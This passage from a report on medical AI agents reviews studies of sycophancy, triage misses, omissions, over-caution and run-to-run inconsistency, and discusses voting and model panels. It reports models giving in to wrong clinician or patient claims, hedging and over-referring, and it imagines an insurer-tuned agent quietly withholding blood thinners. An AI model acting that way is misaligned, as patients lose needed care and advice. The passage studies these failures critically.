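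*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on questions about an earlier year's guideline was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current version. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of models using outdated guidelines, because a model that recalls an old guideline poorly seems less likely to apply it. But a model can't have learned a guideline published after its training ended.

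Web search helps models somewhat in following updated and international guidance. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built test cases from differences between editions of BMJ Best Practice, which also served as a standard in AMIE's trial. In 630 cases the American guidance had recently changed, and in 731 the American and international editions differed. Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence to the updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points and narrowed the gap on international guidance by 4.2 points. The models still did much better when the researchers supplied the right guideline, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent with a search tool will find the local rules.

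Foreign guidelines aren't always a problem. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool for primary care clinics in Africa and found that 99% of its responses matched local guidelines, but evaluators judged that 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice. Some of the potentially harmful responses must therefore have matched the guidelines, so a high match rate is a poor substitute for a safety review.

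### Thirty-five models and 142 recommendations

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) is the broadest test of agreement with one country's guidance. It used all 142 preventive care recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. A language model turned each recommendation into a question from a person in the relevant group, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and asks about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm. The researchers tested 35 models, 28 in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three in both rounds.

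| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched, all models | 55.1% | 67.7% |
| Best model | 66.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash preview) | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Worst model | 45.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 50.4% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Matches on grade C advice | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| Matches on grade I statements | 28.3% | 40.7% |
| Answers that hedged or told the user to seek more information | 98.0% | 84.7% |

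The grades help explain the mismatches. Grade C means the benefit is small and the decision should depend on the doctor's judgement and the patient's preferences. Grade I means the evidence is insufficient. The models matched grade C advice best, probably because a cautious "it depends, ask your doctor" is correct for that grade. They gave much the same kind of answer when the task force had made a clear recommendation.

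Lack of knowledge wasn't the main reason. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for the grade alone, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 94.4% right. GPT-5.5 also matched 96.0% of the recommendations when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The original prompt said that the user wanted only hypothetical, non-binding advice. Removing that sentence raised GPT-5.5's score from 81.3% to 87.8% and lowered Claude Opus 4.8's from 87.8% to 80.6%, so which model came first depended on the prompt.

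Hedging can be a form of misalignment. The 70-year-old smoker needs to hear that the task force recommends the scan, and he may not book one after reading a list of considerations. But matching every recommendation wouldn't guarantee good advice. If he also has advanced cancer, he still fits the group recommended for screening, although finding an aneurysm might not help him. The study included no questions like this and no doctors for comparison, and a language model judged whether each answer matched the recommendation. The study therefore measures how well the models convey official advice to people who fit it.

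### Deference to the patient

An agent can respect a patient's wishes without accepting the patient's diagnosis. In Weisenthal's formula, "I'm more afraid of bleeding than of a stroke" changes the utilities, and the patient is the authority on those. "I'm sure it's only heartburn" is a claim about probabilities. The agent should check it, since patients are sometimes right, but should base the diagnosis on the tests. Accepting the claim unchecked would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to even when that person is wrong.

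In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang measured how much a patient's mistaken belief can mislead a model. They turned 1,273 licensing exam questions into three-round conversations with a simulated patient, after which the model chose one of four options. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, while in the other the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest.

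| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, mistaken patient | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

When the patient believed a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing, and 81.0% of its errors matched the patient's belief. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest share among the six main models, 46.7%. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected by chance. That baseline is probably too low, because they gave the patient the most tempting wrong answer, which a model might often choose even if the patient didn't believe it. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that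 the patient's belief influenced the models.

Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't help. The strongest models were about as accurate with mistaken patients as before, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost a further 13.3 points. Reducing randomness can make a model agree with a patient's mistake more consistently.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-mini, the only one built for extended reasoning, was barely affected. Newer reasoning models may do as well or better. The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn. Some of the drop may reflect the slanted description rather than a tendency to agree, since a human doctor would also find it harder to diagnose a patient who played down the important symptoms.

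### Deference to the doctor

A model may be more likely to follow a doctor's mistake, because the doctor's reasoning sounds more expert. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 20 runs per case. The model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

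When an expert's notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain was surely copying. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no drop.

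The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, which clinicians graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal recommendations on at least one run and 29.6% on more than half of its runs. With high reasoning, GPT-5 repeated 25.9% on at least one run and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who asked GPT-4o again for reassurance would often have got the same dangerous advice, which would have seemed like an independent opinion.

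In a later part of the experiment, a clinician argued with the model's chosen diagnosis. The table shows how often the model gave in.

| Model | Model wrong, clinician right | Model right, clinician wrong but plausible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o gave in to arguments almost every time, so its agreement didn't indicate who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected about three-quarters of the good ones. Making an agent harder to persuade is not an adequate fix for sycophancy, because a patient can also be harmed when the agent rejects a correction from a doctor who has noticed something it missed.

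Most models accepted a clinician's wrong diagnosis more often when it came with supporting reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, abandoning a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% of the time when the clinician only asserted the wrong one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an expert's judgement.

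### The operator's financial interest

The company or hospital that runs an agent also has financial interests. An insurer saves money when patients have fewer scans, and a clinic that charges for each procedure earns more when they have more procedures. The operator usually writes the agent's standing instructions, and could tell the agent to prefer cheaper or more profitable care without the patient or doctor knowing.

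The evidence is indirect. Weisenthal cites a finding that ChatGPT's medical recommendations depended on whether the user was a healthcare provider or an insurance agent. A model can therefore adjust its advice to someone other than the patient, but the finding doesn't show that any operator has exploited this. Basu describes a proposal for labels that would disclose the values built into each medical AI system, including those related to the operator's business model.

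A small financial preference could be very hard to detect. Suppose an insurer's agent counts the cost of the blood thinner as if it were one extra bleed per 100 patients. The agent then recommends the drug only when $3s \ge 3b$, meaning the patient considers a stroke at least as bad as a bleed. Patients who consider a stroke less bad than a bleed, but more than two-thirds as bad, lose a drug that would have served them. Each refusal would look like reasonable caution about bleeding, and the agent would repeat it on every run. An auditor would have to compare many patients with different priorities to find the shifted threshold.

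## How does a bad recommendation harm a patient?

A recommendation can harm a patient who follows it, or do harm by leaving out something the patient needed. The insurer's agent that refuses blood thinners too often would cause the second kind of harm, through strokes that the drug would have prevented. The main causes of harm are a missed emergency, the omission of a needed test or treatment, a wrong drug or dose, needless tests and alarm, and plans that contradict each other between visits. Random and systematic errors can both cause any of these, but not equally often.

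### Most patients see only one answer

A patient who gets one wrong answer can't tell whether the error is random or systematic. Asking again might well correct a random error, but a systematic one would come back every time. A confident reply also gives the patient little reason to ask again.

In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of watch data and asked it to grade their heart health. It gave an F, then a D after the columnist connected their medical records. When they later repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades between C and B−. The columnist's own doctor considered their risk of a heart attack very low.

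The rise from F to D followed new information, so it may have been justified. The later swings are harder to defend. ChatGPT sometimes left the columnist's age, gender or recent blood tests out of its analysis, so different runs may have used different information. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. The column describes one person's experience and doesn't give the number of attempts, so it can't show how common such swings are.

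Repeating the question didn't reveal every problem. Both chatbots relied on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate can be too low by an average of 13%. Neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, though the columnist's doctor ordered that test.

### Two people with the same headache

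The Oxford trial included an example of conflicting advice that could have been fatal for a real patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having one of ten conditions. They chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

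Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Their scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the model also told the first participant to take aspirin, which makes bleeding harder to stop.

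Only the second user said that the headache had come on suddenly, which makes a bleed more likely and should have made the advice more urgent. But the first reply was still dangerous, because the first user's symptoms can also mean meningitis, which the trial's doctors listed as a relevant condition, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. The error is systematic for patients who forget to mention sudden onset if GPT-4o sends them all home, and random if it would have told the same user to go to hospital on another run. Each conversation took place only once, so the trial can't distinguish the two. The first user couldn't have known that adding "suddenly", or perhaps just trying again, would have changed the advice.

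Across the whole trial, the models did much better alone than people did using them. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

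Much of the loss happened after the model had given useful information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. The exchange between user and model had lowered the rate by about 26 points, and it fell by at least another 34 when users gave their final answers. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions users chose were not much more likely to be correct.

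The trial tested older models, which is a good reason not to apply its percentages to current ones. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI told NPR that it had since corrected some of the problems in ChatGPT. Current models may also ask better questions. Tangent, who works in a hospital, calls the tested models "ancient" in the blog post *A Plea to the Labs* and blames the poor results mostly on bad prompting. But patients aren't trained to write prompts, so bad prompting is part of the risk. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better.

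Tests with simulated patients can't answer this question. A language model that replaced the human participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across the ten scenarios didn't follow the same pattern as real people's scores. The same doubt applies to MIRA's simulated patient.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The researchers tested it in January 2026 on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and a statement that might sway the model. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency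 department now). C meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% is based on only 64 of the 960 responses, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It excludes the four classic emergencies that the team also tested.

| Emergency | Missed, with test results and vital signs | Missed, with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
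| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 cases (17%). In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a patient-safety researcher, wondered whether the model had learned enough about uncommon, dangerous conditions. The table suggests a different weakness, since the model recognised an aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) every time but usually underestimated asthma, which is far more common.

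Most of these misses look systematic. In the quoted replies, ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. But the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, which, together with low oxygen and weak breathing, can mean that the lungs are starting to fail. A patient who asked again would probably have got the same advice. The ketoacidosis misses were less consistent, so a second attempt might well have helped. But the 16 versions weren't exact repeats, so the differences between them may come from the wording as well as chance.

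The clearest systematic error occurred in a scenario about suicide in which the patient had thought of a method. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-help message in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 with them, even though the results made the patient no safer.

OpenAI mainly replied that the test didn't resemble normal use. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. The test did rule out follow-up questions by instructing the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

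Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran one version of each vignette through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in different formats. These are the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

| How the model received the case and answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
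|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 17% |
| Patient's own words, free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words, one letter | 21% |

In every free-text answer that counted as a miss, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as C. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model didn't yet have. Scoring such an answer as a final decision can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a conversation. The physician who checked the scoring also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department.

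The answer format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's result, though. With the original prompt and the asthma patient's test results, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and neither study let the patient answer a question, so it is unknown how often ChatGPT Health would miss these emergencies in a full conversation.

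### What goes missing from a plan

An agent can recognise how urgent a problem is and still leave out the test that would identify it. The best evidence on such omissions comes from NOHARM, a set of 100 test cases described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The cases are real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in ten fields, such as cardiology and dermatology. Doctors checked a list of 4,249 possible actions for these cases, and three experts rated each action.

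The experts rated harm on a nine-point scale that covers both taking an inappropriate action and omitting an appropriate one. For a simple urinary infection, for example, prescribing opioids would be an error of commission, and leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission. In the benchmark, an error counts as severe only if all three experts rated it severe.

The first version tested 31 models. The worst could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of all errors. A 2026 revision added 1,000 variants of the cases and focused on 20 recent models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The rate of potential severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The two versions tested different models and tasks, so the higher maximum doesn't mean that models got worse.

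Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model was safer than that, though not by a wide margin. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse when doctors changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice.

Some omissions are systematic because they come from how a developer tuned the model. In the first version, Wu and colleagues measured "restraint", the share of recommended actions that were clearly appropriate rather than of doubtful value. Models with moderate restraint were the safest, so a short, cautious plan can be more dangerous than a fuller one. GPT-5 became safer when the prompt encouraged it to recommend more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely, became less safe.

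When a single item is missing from a long list, random error is probably the more likely cause, since most of the points that ChatGPT-5.5 left out of its knee-surgery lists on one run appeared on another. NOHARM's main harm figures don't show whether a model omits the same test on every run. Either way, the list looks complete to a patient whose plan lacks the test, and the patient has no reason to suspect that another run might have included it.

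The first version also compared models with ten internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases, and the best model was safer than the physicians. In the revision's randomised trial, 101 generalist physicians did better with access to AI, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

These comparisons may make the models look somewhat better than they are. Eight language models generated the original list of actions, so it may lack some that only a doctor would think of. A busy physician may also leave routine advice out of a written answer but give it in person, and that would count as an omission. Most of the cases were not urgent, so the results may not apply to an emergency department.

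### Wrong drugs and doses

Errors of commission make up a smaller share of the severe errors in NOHARM than errors of omission, but a wrong drug can harm a patient quickly. An agent might prescribe a blood thinner that builds up in a patient with kidney failure, or confuse a weekly dose with a daily one.

A mistake caused by a gap in what the model has learned is more likely to be systematic, because the gap is there on every run. A dosing error is more likely to be random, as when Llama-3.1-8B ordered different doses for the same patient. Copied mistakes may fall in between, since GPT-4o often repeated a clinician's dangerous advice on some runs but not on most.

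A random error can have lasting effects once it becomes a prescription. The agent may choose the wrong dose on only one run in 50, but the patient who is prescribed that dose takes it every day until somebody notices. The label on the box shows only that dose, so the patient can't tell from it that the other 49 runs would have chosen a different one.

### Needless tests and alarm

A model can avoid missing emergencies by sending almost everyone to hospital, but needless scans can expose patients to radiation and turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to further procedures. They also take up appointments that sicker patients need.

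Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) measures both sides of this trade-off in current models. It gives each model a summary of a synthetic patient's symptoms and history and checks whether the model flags a dangerous condition that needs urgent tests or referral. The table shows five of the 20 models.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
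| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 missed about as few serious cases as GPT-5.2 and raised far fewer false alarms. But serious illness is uncommon in primary care, so even this lower false alarm rate could lead to many needless referrals. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a serious condition, the model would flag about 49 of them and about 263 of the 950 benign cases, which is more than five false alarms for every serious case caught.

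These rates are only a rough guide to what would happen in real care. Cortico sells clinical software, AI reviewers wrote much of the reference used to check the scoring rules, and the benchmark leaves out many of the harder cases. The models couldn't question or examine patients, and a doctor with the same limits might refer more patients too.

Over-caution is more often systematic than random, because a model tends to make the same error with similar patients. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 31 of 32 responses about a young adult with minor rectal bleeding. Across all the conditions that were safe to monitor at home, it did so in 95.3% of responses when it had no test results or vital signs, and in 34.4% when it had them. The alarming heart grades were less consistent, and another attempt could produce a much better grade. A patient frightened by one F can't tell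 whether it came from a persistent bias or from chance.

### Plans that conflict between visits

Random variation is more likely than systematic error to cause contradictions between visits, since a purely systematic error would repeat the same bad plan. For example, an agent might replace a patient's warfarin with apixaban, another blood thinner, at one visit. If it doesn't receive the updated drug list at the next visit, it might renew the warfarin. A patient who takes both could bleed dangerously, even though either drug alone might have been reasonable.

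The risk that a patient's plan will change grows with the number of visits. Suppose an agent recommends plan A on 85% of runs and plan B on the rest. Two visits produce different plans 25.5% of the time, which happens to match GPT-5.2's rate for the cancer patients in South Korea. Over four visits, the chance of at least one change is 48%. An agent that reads its earlier plan will probably contradict itself less often, but it may also repeat an earlier mistake.

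This is the only route to harm in which the patient may see the results of more than one run, but the patient usually can't tell whether the plan changed because of a new test result, a software update or chance. A patient who assumes the newest plan is the best informed may give up a good treatment for no medical reason.

### Potential harm and documented injury

All the error rates above describe potential harm. Bean and colleagues used participants who were only imagining their symptoms, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used invented patients. NOHARM's patients were real, but the models didn't treat them, so the experts judged what could happen if someone followed the advice directly. In practice, a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, a patient may ignore the advice, and someone whose symptoms worsen may go to hospital anyway. The injury rate should therefore be lower than the error rate, but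 none of these studies can show by how much.

None of these studies documents a patient injured by a diagnostic agent, and their designs could not have detected such an injury. Tangent mentions people who poisoned themselves after mistaking a chatbot's cleaning advice for dietary advice, and suggests the chatbot may have been GPT-3.5. This account is second-hand, includes no medical record or transcript, and concerns a general chatbot, so it is weak evidence about diagnostic agents.

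The shortage of documented cases isn't good evidence that injuries are rare. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million were seriously harmed, there would be more than 40 cases a day, yet a study of 100 patients would almost certainly find none. A hospital may never learn that a patient consulted a chatbot before arriving, and a test that nobody ordered leaves no result to investigate. To show that a random error caused an injury, an investigator would have to rerun the case, which requires the original conversation and access to the same version of the model.

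Any count of injuries would also need a comparison with what patients would otherwise have done. Tangent argues that a model's refusal to diagnose can also lead to deaths, and cites estimates that preventable medical errors kill at least 44,000 people a year in the United States. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR that chatbots' advice is substantially better than nothing. NOHARM's result for doing nothing supports that view for patients with no other source of care. But people in the Oxford trial who could search the web did at least as well as those who used a chatbot, so patients with other options may have gained little from 2024 models.

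## Which technical measures reduce the risk, and which only hide it?

Some technical measures prevent bad recommendations. Others only make an agent's answers more consistent, so it scores better on repeatability tests while just as many patients get bad advice. Two imaginary agents, each right 80% of the time, illustrate the difference. The erratic agent gives bad advice on about one run in five, whoever the patient is, while the steady agent always gives bad advice to the same fifth of patients. Many measures reduce the erratic agent's errors but not the steady agent's.

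### Fixed seeds and temperature 0

If a hospital fixed the erratic agent's seed, its answer for a given patient would no longer change between runs, but about 20% of patients would still get a wrong answer. Rerunning the agent would not reveal those patients, because five runs with a fixed seed are only "one draw repeated", as Bellibatlu and colleagues put it.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. The effect is less predictable when the model reasons at length before answering, because choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the most likely conclusion.

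In the order experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, lowering the temperature made both small agents far more consistent but hardly more successful.

Fixed settings are still useful for investigations because engineers can replay a case and check whether a change in the prompt or the software caused a different order.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, the agent handles the same case several times and the software returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and each of five independent runs is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

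$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Voting helps only where the right answer is already more likely than any single wrong answer. With more than two possible answers, a right answer that appears in 40% of runs can still win if the wrong runs are split among several alternatives.

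An agent's average accuracy doesn't show whether taking a majority vote over repeated runs will help. If each run is right 80% of the time for half the patients and 40% of the time for the rest, the average is 60%. A majority vote over five runs raises it to 63%, gaining 14 points on the easier half and losing 8 on the harder half. With unlimited runs, the agent would always be right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder one, so its accuracy would fall to 50%.

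The jump from 80% to 94% also assumes that the runs are independent, with the same 80% chance for every patient. In practice, all the runs use the same model and the same record, with the same X-ray missing, and they may find the same guideline page. Whatever misleads one run will probably mislead the others. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies:

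$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two votes being correct. For the erratic agent $\rho$ is 0, and for the steady one it is 1. As $N$ grows, the variance falls towards $\rho\,p(1-p)$ instead of zero. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five runs reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent runs would, and no number of runs can reduce it more than two independent runs would.

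Voting has produced very small gains in tests on medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tried voting with eight models on 200 radiology questions, mostly with 20 samples per question. Without reference material, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to real harm, fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Voting may have had little room to improve on the baseline, greedy decoding, because that method already favors likely answers.

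Voting can reduce accuracy on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science problems, using self-consistency as another name for this kind of voting. For most of the problems, a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. Two low-compute methods for identifying the problems where voting would help didn't prevent this.

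Treatment plans are also harder to vote on than multiple-choice answers. Five runs might all recommend a blood thinner, with two listing apixaban, two warfarin and one dabigatran. If the software keeps only the drugs that appear in most runs, the final plan will include no blood thinner. To avoid this, the software would have to vote on the type of drug before the specific drug.

Voting does little to reduce omissions either. When ChatGPT-5.5 listed points for knee surgeons to raise, it covered about 150 of 180 necessary points on each of three runs. The totals imply that 153 points appeared on at least two runs, so a majority vote would have covered only about three more points than a single run. Combining the three lists would have covered 171 points, but would also have included the harmful content from every run.

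### Disagreement as a warning

A vote discards how divided the runs were. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether that information could reveal wrong answers. They asked open-weight models each question ten times and measured how widely the answers were spread. The spread was more useful for detecting wrong answers than voting with the same number of samples, which changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

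| Questions | Chance that a wrong answer has more spread than a right one | Accuracy gained by answering only the more confident half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 73% | 10.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 69% | 10.3 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 58% | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients should go next) | 56% | 4.3 |

A useless signal would score 50% in the middle column. The emergency department questions are the closest of the four to a diagnostic agent's work, and the signal was weakest there. On these questions, the models' average agreement with themselves was 0.83 when they were right and 0.79 when they were wrong.

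The gains in the last column also require leaving half the questions unanswered. A stricter rule can leave even more unanswered. If the erratic agent chose between two options and a hospital accepted its answer only when five runs agreed, the hospital would have to pass 67% of patients to a doctor. Only about one in 1,000 of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the steady agent, the same rule would pass no patients to a doctor, and 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

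Real models often repeat the same error when sampled again. Wind and colleagues found that 34 models made high-risk errors on an average of 12.0% of questions. Two-thirds of those errors had a confidence score of at least 0.80, where 1 means that every repeated sample gave the same answer. Eryılmaz and colleagues likewise conclude that disagreement can help sort cases but can't establish that an answer is correct.

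The number of runs needed depends on the model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the correlation between Gemini 3 Pro's consistency and its accuracy rose from 0.35 with five repetitions to about 0.51 with 15. For GPT-5 it rose only from 0.38 to 0.41, and GPT-4o showed no significant link at any number of repetitions. A hospital would therefore have to test whether inconsistent answers are a useful warning of errors for its own model and kind of case.

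Asking the model to reason more carefully or check its work was less reliable than measuring disagreement. Eryılmaz and colleagues compared 12 prompting techniques in 176 tests. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the plain prompt in 52 tests and significantly lower in 54. Techniques with several rounds of checking lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

### Panels of different models

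A different model may catch an error that the original model would repeat on every run. Wu and colleagues tested this on the NOHARM cases. An "advisor" model wrote a plan, and instead of voting, one or two "guardian" models then read everything written so far and revised the plan to reduce harm.

The five best three-model panels scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1) and 4.9 points higher than the best two-model panels. The safety score weights each error by its severity, so an 8-point gain doesn't mean that 8% fewer patients would be hurt. The gain may also be somewhat inflated. The team tried far more panels than single models and compared the best of each on the same 100 cases, so the top five panels are more likely to include some that scored well by chance.

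The results on diversity depend less on selecting the best-performing panels. Wu and colleagues scored each panel's diversity from 1, for the same model in all three roles, to 3, for three models from three companies. Safety rose by about 5 points for each step on that scale. The best panel used Llama 4 Scout as the advisor, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA 1.0, a system that looks up medical sources.

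Wind and colleagues had less success with voting panels. They combined open models in four groups of three, and on average the groups did slightly worse than their best member. Without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. The different methods may explain the conflict with NOHARM. Omissions cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and a guardian can add a test that the advisor left out, but a vote on a multiple-choice question can only select an answer that some model has already given.

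The three strongest models don't necessarily make the best panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are individually accurate, and also when they share a developer or base architecture. A somewhat weaker model from another company might catch more of the others' mistakes.

### When every model reads the same evidence

Giving every model in a panel the same search results can remove much of the panel's variety. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with a report that an automated search had compiled from a radiology knowledge base. All the models received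 the same report for a given question.

| | No report | Shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models that chose the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions where the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |

The report made the average model more accurate and greatly increased agreement among the models, but the panel's most common answer was right slightly less often, by four questions, which could easily be chance. Still, a doctor who saw 97% of models agree would probably feel more confident than one who saw 85% agree, though they would have no better reason to trust the panel.

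Weak models gained the most from reading the report. Gemma-3-4B went from 86 right answers to 121, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest without the report, fell from 148 to 142. On the worst-affected question, the share of models that answered correctly fell by 79 percentage points, or about 27 of the 34 models. A panel whose members each search separately might avoid some of these shared errors, though they could still find the same misleading page.

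Better evidence can reduce risk far more than voting, if the agent can get it. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation by a clinician who knew the answer, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. A search tool doesn't know the answer beforehand, so these figures are an upper limit. With an automated multi-step search, accuracy reached only 78.1% and high-risk errors fell only to 10.3%. The share of questions with a confident high-risk error stayed at 8.0%.

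### Rules that check each order

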